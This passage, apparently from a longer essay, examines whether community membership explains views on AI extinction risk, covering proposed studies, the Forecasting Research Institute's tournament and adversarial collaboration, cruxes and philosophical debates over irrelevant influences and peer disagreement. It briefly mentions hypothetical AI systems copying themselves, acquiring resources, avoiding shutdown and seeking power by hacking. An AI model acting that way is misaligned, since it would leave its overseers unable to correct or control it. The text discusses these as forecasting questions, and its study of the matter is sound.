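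Researchers can reduce the bias from studying only people who stay in a community by following everyone who joins, including those who leave. Some leavers may not reply, and researchers then have to assume that they resemble those who do. People who left because they found the group absurd may be the least willing to answer its emails, so an independent team should contact leavers and pay them to take part.

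### A study that could separate the two

A feasible study would need one sample to measure selection and another to measure influence. For selection, researchers could survey 5,000 new computer science students at a dozen universities before classes begin, then repeat the survey every year for three years. About 190 students would join AI safety groups if they joined at the same rate as people in the opening example. The researchers should also follow students who join ordinary machine-learning laboratories, to see whether they were already sceptical about AI risk or became sceptical after joining.

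To measure influence, several introductory AI safety courses could pool 600 borderline applicants and randomly choose half to start immediately. The other half would be guaranteed a place a year later, which is easier to accept than a rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of concerned people from 50% to 65%, the study would need about 170 people in each half at the end. With Fodor and Tidmarsh's dropout rate of 42%, it would have to start with almost 300 people in each half. The courses could also assign participants to discussion groups at random, so that some people would meet more worried classmates than others.

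Everyone should answer the same question about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They should also say what they have read about AI, whose judgement they trust and how many of their friends work on AI safety or machine learning. An independent team should collect the answers and keep them from the people who decide on admissions, since applicants might otherwise exaggerate their worry to get in. Course applicants would answer when they apply, when the first course ends and a year after the draw, just before the second half of applicants starts. In the analysis, the researchers should count everyone in the half the draw assigned them to, even people who quit or take another course.

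| Result | Favours |
|---|---|
| Future members of a safety group are more worried than their classmates before university starts | Selection |
| Future members resemble their classmates at first and become more worried only after joining | Influence |
| A year after the draw, people who took the course are more worried than people still waiting | Influence of the course |
| Both halves change by the same amount | Neither the course nor its members had a detectable influence |
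| People with more worried classmates in their discussion group become more worried themselves | Influence of peers |

Suppose 40% of course applicants are concerned at the start, compared with 10% of computer science students who never apply. A year later, the figures are 55% for people who took the course, 45% for people still waiting and 10% for non-applicants. Of the 45-point gap between course-takers and non-applicants, 30 points existed before the course and the course added 10. The remaining 5 came from whatever else happened to applicants that year, such as news they followed or friends they already had. Some of the 30 points may also reflect earlier influence, such as a video or an older sibling. The yearly survey of students could trace only the part of that influence that began after they reached university.

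## What happens when people from opposed communities argue for weeks?

If communities shape their members' views, people might move towards another community's views after arguing with its members for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts.

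*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, each team saw another team's reasoning. The institute could not reward anyone in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so on such questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were, possibly because they usually discussed the subject with people who agreed with them.

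*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported that after months of argument, participants still disagreed widely and had converged very little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the final figures. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

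Some readers thought the two sides had not argued enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb it while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wasn't prepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten such people existed.

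### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

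The study's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the usual one. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous humanity would not count.

Participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when people became combative. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

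| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one raised an estimate only to correct a typo. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

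The six decreases are weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the response of policymakers and the public. Another now expected AI to take over without causing an existential catastrophe. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The debate may still have contributed to the decreases, since sceptics often argued that society would respond to danger, and one of the three who mentioned policy had been thinking harder about regulation. A comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate would have shown how much the debate added.

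Opponents in other fields don't always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lack of movement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said themselves. But the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and the concerned group left out the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous.

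### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for longer forecasts on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what chance of existential catastrophe they would give if it happened. The institute then calculated the chance they would have to give if it didn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to a person's current estimate.

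Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example of an almost perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so they would agree about extinction once they knew whether it had.

None of the real questions came close to this. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues work through this question's score for a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

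| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The score uses a compromise between the two forecasts of the event, which comes to about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

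Rosenberg and colleagues put the new gap at 21.48 points, about one point less than the current gap. They report this as a reduction of about 5%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Their disagreement still shrinks on average because the answer is more likely to be no, which would reassure Yael.

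However, Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The expected gap falls only because it is calculated with a compromise 22.2% chance of a yes, which makes reassuring news more likely than Yael thinks it is. So a crux can close a large gap only if two people disagree strongly about whether something will happen and agree that it would matter a great deal, as Alice and Bob do. Blake and Yael are only 16.5 points apart on the METR question, and Blake thinks the answer barely matters.

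People with very low estimates also can't consistently think they're likely to raise them much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%. The median sceptic would have gone up to 1% if METR had reached that conclusion, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would. Resolving several cruxes might close more of the gap than resolving one, but the institute didn't ask about combinations.

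Some popular topics of debate were not cruxes. The median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing of AI systems before release. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how dangerous AI had become.

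People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them became less worried within two months because AI was getting more political attention. Sceptics could also be wrong about what would persuade them. They said they wanted real demonstrations of danger, but the median sceptic expected their estimate to rise only from about 0.1% to 0.2% if an expensive AI system sought power, for example by hacking, and its developer then tried to disable it. Asking the same sceptics again after the attack on Hugging Face would show whether a real incident changes their estimates more than an imagined one.

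### Waiting for their own side

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Paul Christiano, would say that their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe had halved. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

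The table shows how much the median member of each group would learn from each answer, as a percentage of what that person would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

These percentages look tiny because they are measured against knowing the future, which would be very informative, but the changes in people's estimates would be large. If the researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. If the superforecasters reached 5%, the median sceptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

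This could be deference to people such as Christiano, or it could be a sensible use of evidence. If several well-informed people who are worried about AI all become much less worried by 2030, they have probably learned something, and anyone who trusts their reasoning should expect to find it convincing too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

The sizes of the changes are some evidence that participants weren't simply copying their peers. People who did so would halve their estimates when the researchers did, but the median concerned participant would cut theirs by about three quarters. Sceptics who copied the superforecasters would go to 5%, not 1%. But these were ten-minute forecasts from about ten people on each side, and someone who partly deferred to their peers could give almost any number.

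A better test would separate the peers' opinions from their reasons. Researchers could ask participants how much their own views would change if their peers changed their minds for reasons the participants had read and found weak. Participants who still expected a large change would be deferring to their peers. Those who expected no change would have been treating their peers' opinions as a sign of evidence they hadn't seen yet.

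Both explanations make it hard for the two communities to converge. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates if the researchers became less worried, and the other two would become less worried themselves. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so any response would depend on why they had changed their minds. By the institute's measure, learning the answer to this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, the largest increase for any question. The sceptics' reaction isn't unreasonable, since concerned researchers who become less worried are only moving towards what the sceptics already believe. But if people on each side all wait for their peers to move first, a group could be slow to react to new evidence and then change its view all at once.

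### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

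| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because the median in each row can come from a different person.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is fair, and several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. But the two groups still disagree about this century, and most of all about extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. The groups may also agree about the year 3023 partly because nobody knows much about it.

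Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to adopt the technology slowly or choose not to adopt it.

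The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to a complicated world and preferred to start from how slowly things have usually changed.

One concerned participant noticed that each side was multiplying different probabilities. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Four such steps, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, would give a risk of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Four such steps, each with a 95% chance, would give a survival probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and so a risk of 19%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although none of the individual numbers sounds extreme. Both lists describe the same future,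 so a consistent person's chances of extinction and survival should add up to 100%. Having every participant fill in both lists would show how much of the gap depends on which list they start with.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about the concerned group's trust in theory. One suspected special pleading unless the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which usually takes several steps. The first reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. The reader thought it counts heavily against such an argument if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records.

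### Who took part?

Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the institute had picked the unmoved superforecasters because they thought the risk was low. They had also kept that view through a tournament designed to encourage persuasion, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Defenders of the result replied that the tournament hadn't selected its superforecasters for scepticism, yet they had barely changed their views either. One of the two sceptical domain experts added that 80 hours of work could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but it hadn't.

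Selection was at least as strong among the concerned participants. The institute first asked staff at Open Phil, which funded the study, to recommend people, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists at organisations such as Rethink Priorities. According to the institute's summary, the group came through Open Phil staff and the wider effective altruism community. The institute wanted people who could present the concerned view clearly, and such people may not be typical of those who hold it.

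So the study's two groups differed in community as well as in their views on AI risk. Concerned participants may trust alignment researchers because they are worried about AI or because their community respects those researchers. The finding about theoretical arguments has the same problem, since it may have more to do with effective altruism or forecasting than with AI risk. To separate the effects of view and community, the institute would also need worried superforecasters and sceptical members of the AI safety community. If the sceptics treated Christiano's opinion as a crux and the worried superforecasters didn't, community would be the better explanation.

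The two sides didn't get the same preparation, either. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Phil and other material its staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Phil and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar programme for the concerned participants, who also spent less than half as long on the project. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades people who are concerned.

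A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Peer review can catch errors in the analysis but can't correct for the people the institute didn't recruit. The study also didn't test the effect of the answer format, which was large in the "1 in X" experiment on college graduates.

### Who was right about AI progress?

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

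| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In the tournament, the superforecasters had expected an AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

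The four results aren't independent, because language models improved quickly at many things at once. If they were, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on the question.

Across all 38 questions, which covered other subjects as well as AI, the experts' advantage also disappeared, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, but both technologies fell far short of both groups' forecasts. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts in general expect technology to advance quickly, and AI did.

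Faster progress weakens the sceptics' argument that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction is unlikely to arrive before 2100. It has less bearing on their other arguments, such as that killing everyone would be difficult or that people may keep control, so someone can expect very capable AI next year and still think extinction unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer the views of the worried or the unworried. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

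More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have forecast AI's abilities better for a second time, but it would take separate evidence to resolve the sceptics' doubts about whether such a system would want to kill everyone, or could.

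## If a belief can be traced to a person's community, is that a reason to doubt it?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen could choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no view on which had the better philosophers, and picked Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths from synthetic ones. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because it is true just because of what its words mean. "All bachelors are tetchy", if true, is synthetic because its truth also depends on what bachelors are like. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that any truths were analytic. Cohen studied Quine's arguments in his second year and decided they were bad.

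In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen observes that most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard reject the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't believe this is a coincidence, so he concludes that in some sense he accepts the distinction because he studied at Oxford. This disturbs him, because studying at Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is sound.

People who disagree about AI risk may be in the same position. Communities do influence their members, and weeks of argument between concerned and sceptical forecasters barely changed either side's estimates. Someone who joined an AI safety group at university and now fears extinction might have been a sceptic if they had joined a robotics laboratory instead. Cohen wrote his argument about beliefs that people get from their upbringing, but it is easy to adapt:

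1. It is irrational to hold a view over a rival view when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer your view if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds for it are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people can see that they hold their community's view of AI risk because they joined that community, and not because they have better grounds than people elsewhere.
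4. Therefore these people's views on AI risk are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure that his argument is sound, but he finds it hard to say what is wrong with it. It does not threaten every belief that people learned from others. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round would probably think it flat if their parents had taught them that, but they can still point to overwhelming evidence that it is round, so premise 3 is false of them. The premise is true of people who can find no difference between themselves and their opponents except where they each happened to study. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) similarly argues that Cohen himself should lose confidence at once if he thinks that the Harvard reasons are just as weighty and that each side is merely more familiar with its own.

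People might reject premise 3 because they know their own side's case in more depth. For example, a safety researcher has heard replies to objections that most sceptics think are decisive. Cohen considers this defence and rejects it. He probably heard a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than he would have at Harvard, but Harvard students probably heard an equally deep case against it. The difference in depth explains how intelligent people can disagree, but it doesn't give either side a reason to think its own view is right.

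### Evolution and the biology class

Rejecting a claim merely because of how people came to believe it is known as the genetic fallacy. Many people believe in evolution because they learned about it in a biology class, and some of them would reject it if they had gone to a different school. This doesn't discredit evolution, because biologists teach it in response to evidence such as fossils and similarities in DNA. If that evidence had pointed elsewhere, biology classes would probably teach something else. What the class teaches is therefore connected to whether evolution is true, whereas Cohen's wish to see Europe had no connection to the meaning of "bachelor".

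A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Similarly, "you only think AI is dangerous because you read *Superintelligence*" may be true without being a reason to doubt the belief, if the book contains good arguments. The same goes for "you only think AI is safe because you build it", if building it taught the person how such systems fail.

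In one online discussion about why so many effective altruists expect very powerful AI soon, a participant said the main reason was that the evidence supported it. They said that explaining the belief through the movement's history was like explaining why biologists believe in genes by telling a historical story. Another participant replied that how a belief arose and whether it is correct are separate questions, and that someone can ask the first without prejudging the second. Both had a point. But "we believe it because it's correct" can't reassure anyone who doubts the belief, and sceptics can say the same about their own view.

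### Does the origin of a belief add anything to the disagreement?

White thinks Cohen was worried only because intelligent people disagreed with him. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016), White tests this idea by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still be worried, but he thinks this is because smart, well-taught people would disagree with Cohen, and it matters little that they don't exist.

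If White is right, a safety researcher who realises they would have been a sceptic in another department has learned almost nothing new, because they already knew that the other department was full of intelligent sceptics.

Vavova disagrees, because people can have reason to distrust a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not make their beliefs any more trustworthy. She treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake, and either can occur without much of the other.

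In her main example, you watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that they do. Then the experimenters write to say that half the videos contained hidden images that made people find the data compelling. They won't tell you which video you saw. You can't reasonably reply that pets do help, that you believe they help, and that you must therefore have seen the ordinary video, because that reply relies on the judgement you now have reason to doubt.

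Vavova doesn't say exactly how much confidence you should lose, but made-up numbers can illustrate it. Suppose you began with no opinion, people who saw the ordinary video judge the data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw the hidden images are always convinced. Before the letter, you could be 90% confident. After it, you have to allow for having seen either video. You would have been convinced 95% of the time if pets help (the average of 90% and 100%) and 55% of the time if they don't (the average of 10% and 100%). Your confidence should therefore fall to 95 ÷ (95 + 55), or about 63%. The letter removes most of the support that your judgement gave the claim, but it gives you no reason to think that pets don't help.

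Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. By this test, Cohen probably should have been less confident. He thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good at training philosophers, and since they taught incompatible views, at least one of them was misleading its students. He had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. If he had known that Quine was far more charismatic than Oxford's philosophers, he could reasonably have suspected that it was Harvard's students who were unduly influenced, and worried less.

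Her principle rules out some common defences of a belief without requiring people to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything. That requirement would lead to doubt about everything, because nobody could meet it without relying on some of their own beliefs. But a worried person can't show that the AI safety community is reliable by saying it was right about AI risk, nor can a sceptic show that machine-learning researchers are reliable by saying they saw through the hype. Accuracy on questions with known answers would be independent evidence of reliability, although the short-term results of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament favoured neither the worried nor the unworried.

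### Breaking one's own rules

Elga (2008) proposes a narrower test in *Lucky to be rational*. He thinks people should lose confidence in a belief when its origin suggests they broke their own standards of reasoning. He compares this to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair pilots' judgement while leaving them feeling fine. A pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, should doubt the calculation even if it was perfect.

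If Oxford and Harvard taught the same standards but students at both trusted their local experts too much, then Cohen, like the pilot, had a special reason to doubt his belief. If the two universities taught different standards and their students applied them perfectly, Elga thinks Cohen had no such reason. At least one university's standards would be wrong, but Elga sees this as part of the much more general problem that anyone's way of reasoning could be consistent and still mistaken. People have to judge by some method, even after they learn that a coin toss settled which one they use, so he thinks it is sometimes reasonable for them to conclude that they got lucky.

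Schechter, replying to Elga, describes the opposing intuition that people should hold a belief less firmly if it partly depends on something irrelevant, because such a belief does not reflect the evidence alone. Elga's view is lenient towards a community that consistently applies bad standards.

Both kinds of case occur in the dispute over AI risk. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration trusted different kinds of argument, which looks like a difference in standards, so Elga's test would let both keep their views. But a worried person who accepts a seven-step argument about AI because their friends do, and would reject one about the economy, is violating their own standards. A sceptic does the same by demanding experiments before taking extinction seriously while assuming without any that engineers will solve each problem in time. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*,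 discusses psychological research suggesting that people judge evidence on subjects such as global warming by how well it fits their politics. Few people would defend judging evidence that way, so Elga's view also implies that someone who noticed themselves doing it should become less confident in their belief.

### How far should people move towards each other?

Someone who accepts that the other side's opinion is evidence still needs to decide how much to change their own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give an epistemic peer's view the same weight as their own. A peer here is someone they would have expected, before considering the disputed question, to be equally likely to get it right.

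Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about which horse won. If you could be 70% confident that you were right just because the view was yours, then after 100 such disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would conclude that you were a much better judge than your friend without checking a single result. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that you should be only 50% confident each time.

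Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects this equal weight view because it ignores how well each person assessed the original evidence. If two people misread the evidence in opposite ways, splitting the difference doesn't make their new opinion reasonable. On his view, the right response depends on all their evidence, including the fact that they disagree.

It is unclear how two people should split the difference on AI risk. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The midpoint of the percentages is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's estimate but more than 80 times the sceptics'. Moving both groups' odds by the same factor until they meet gives about 1.7%. Two people could therefore agree to weigh each other's views equally and still disagree about which number to adopt.

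The equal weight view would also rarely require the two sides to adopt a middle position, because each can deny that the other is a peer. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is smart and well informed but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann would therefore expect Beth to be wrong about abortion, even without relying on her own view of it. A worried researcher may similarly think that a sceptic is wrong about whether AI will have goals of its own and whether theory can be trusted, and so expect the sceptic to be wrong about extinction.

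This reply is weaker if all of those views came from the same source. Someone who learned from one community that AI is dangerous, that theory can be trusted and that AI will have its own goals can't use two of these beliefs as an independent check on the third. A sceptic whose department taught them the opposite has the same problem. The two would do better to judge each other on questions where they agree what a good answer looks like, such as how accurately each describes current systems.

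Elga accepts that 99 peers who assessed a question independently should heavily outweigh one person's own opinion. But they would count as far fewer than 99 opinions if they agreed because of deference or an information cascade.

### Motives on both sides

People who doubt a view of AI risk because of where it comes from often point to what its holders gain from it. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Many of them do depend on funders who consider the risk serious, and would have to find other work if they decided it was negligible. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so anyone who discounts the experts' view for this reason should discount his too.

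Concern about AI risk can also bring a sense of purpose and, as some LessWrong users have complained, status. One longtime AI risk researcher first contacted Yudkowsky in 2008 while looking for the best way to use their life. The desire for meaning came first, but it wasn't enough to persuade the researcher, who was still not very convinced a year later and spent months arguing with people who were. Fighting climate change, which the researcher had previously preferred, could also have given their life meaning.

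Sceptics have their own reasons to hope that they are right. In 2015 Bostrom asked Hinton why he kept working on AI although he expected governments to misuse it, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He wasn't arguing that AI was safe, but someone who loves their research has a reason to hope that it won't kill anyone. Gowers's fear of new obligations suggests that people outside the field may also prefer not to be convinced of the risk.

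Norms against speculation, such as the one behind van Erven's regret about taking AI Impacts' survey, are harder to classify as a motive. Scientists have good reason to be cautious in this way, since it protects them from many false alarms. But if researchers in a field avoid speculating about unprecedented events, they will probably say little about them whether the danger is large or small, so their silence is weak evidence that the danger is small.

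Critics allege commercial motives both for warning about AI and for saying it is safe. Dowling thinks that AI executives' warnings are partly fundraising, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Hinton has complained that the big AI companies lobby for less regulation, which is easier to win if politicians believe the technology is safe. A company could profit from either message, and if its executives would have a commercial reason for whatever they said, that reason doesn't help us decide which of their statements to believe.

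The strongest version of the allegation, that AI executives invented the danger to advertise their products, is false. People who worried about it were already attending the fourth annual Singularity Summit in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded and six years before OpenAI was. Executives could still be repeating an old warning because it now suits them. If so, their warnings would deserve little weight, but their motives would not affect whether the arguments they borrowed are sound.

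### How much is a community's endorsement worth?

The value of a community's endorsement depends on how often the community would endorse a claim if it were true and how often if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number by which to multiply the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsement if true ÷ chance of endorsement if false)

Suppose you think a claim about AI risk has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then a community endorses it. If the community endorses 90% of true claims like this one and 10% of false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 9, making them 1 to 1, or 50%. If you learn that the community is keen on alarming claims and would endorse 60% of the false ones, its endorsement multiplies the original odds by only 1.5, making them 1 to 6, or about 14%.

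The table adds a dismissive community, which endorses 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones. All the figures are invented.

| Community | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | 10% becomes, if it endorses | 10% becomes, if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Easily alarmed | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Dismissive | 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |

A biased community's judgement is most informative when it goes against the bias. The easily alarmed community rejects 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so its rejection divides the odds that a claim is true by four, while its endorsement barely changes them. The dismissive community's endorsement multiplies the odds by four, and its rejection changes them little. If machine-learning researchers are as reluctant to speculate as some of them say, a warning from them should count for more than the same warning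 from a safety organisation. An AI safety organisation that announced the danger was small would deserve similar attention.

If a community endorsed every claim it heard, its endorsement would multiply the odds by one and leave the estimate at 10%. An endorsement would make a claim less likely only if the community were more likely to endorse false claims than true ones. Showing that people would have believed in AI risk whether or not it was real therefore removes a reason to agree with them without giving a reason to think they are wrong. The same applies to showing that sceptics would have dismissed the risk either way.

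The formula is also limited to testimony, where someone relies on a community's judgment. If a member offers an argument, other people can examine whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows, and neither depends on who pays the member. Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence, for example, would be just as strong if an AI company had paid for it.

Arguments about AI risk often contain testimony. When a sceptic multiplies four 20% chances together, anyone can check the multiplication, but each 20% is a judgement that years in a community may have shaped. That influence can lower our trust in the number, though it can't show that the number is wrong. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that a belief's suspicious origin is sometimes a reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief. Someone who got their 20%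 from colleagues could estimate it again after reading the best cases for 2% and for 80%.

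## How can expert opinion be compared fairly across communities?

Someone who looked up expert opinion on AI risk in late 2026 could find a median of 25% from the Summit on Existential Security, 5% from authors of AI papers, and either 10% or 2% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It would be easy to conclude that summit attendees are five times as worried as the authors, with LEAP's experts somewhere in between. But these numbers describe different events, under different assumptions, at different times. A fair comparison takes six steps:

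1. Decide whom the survey should represent, and list those people before asking them anything.
2. Ask everyone about the same outcome, by the same deadline, under the same conditions and at about the same time.
3. Report who declined or dropped out.
4. Publish the whole distribution of answers.
5. Work out which parts of the question each group knows about.
6. Check each group's earlier forecasts where the answers are known.

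### Choosing the people first

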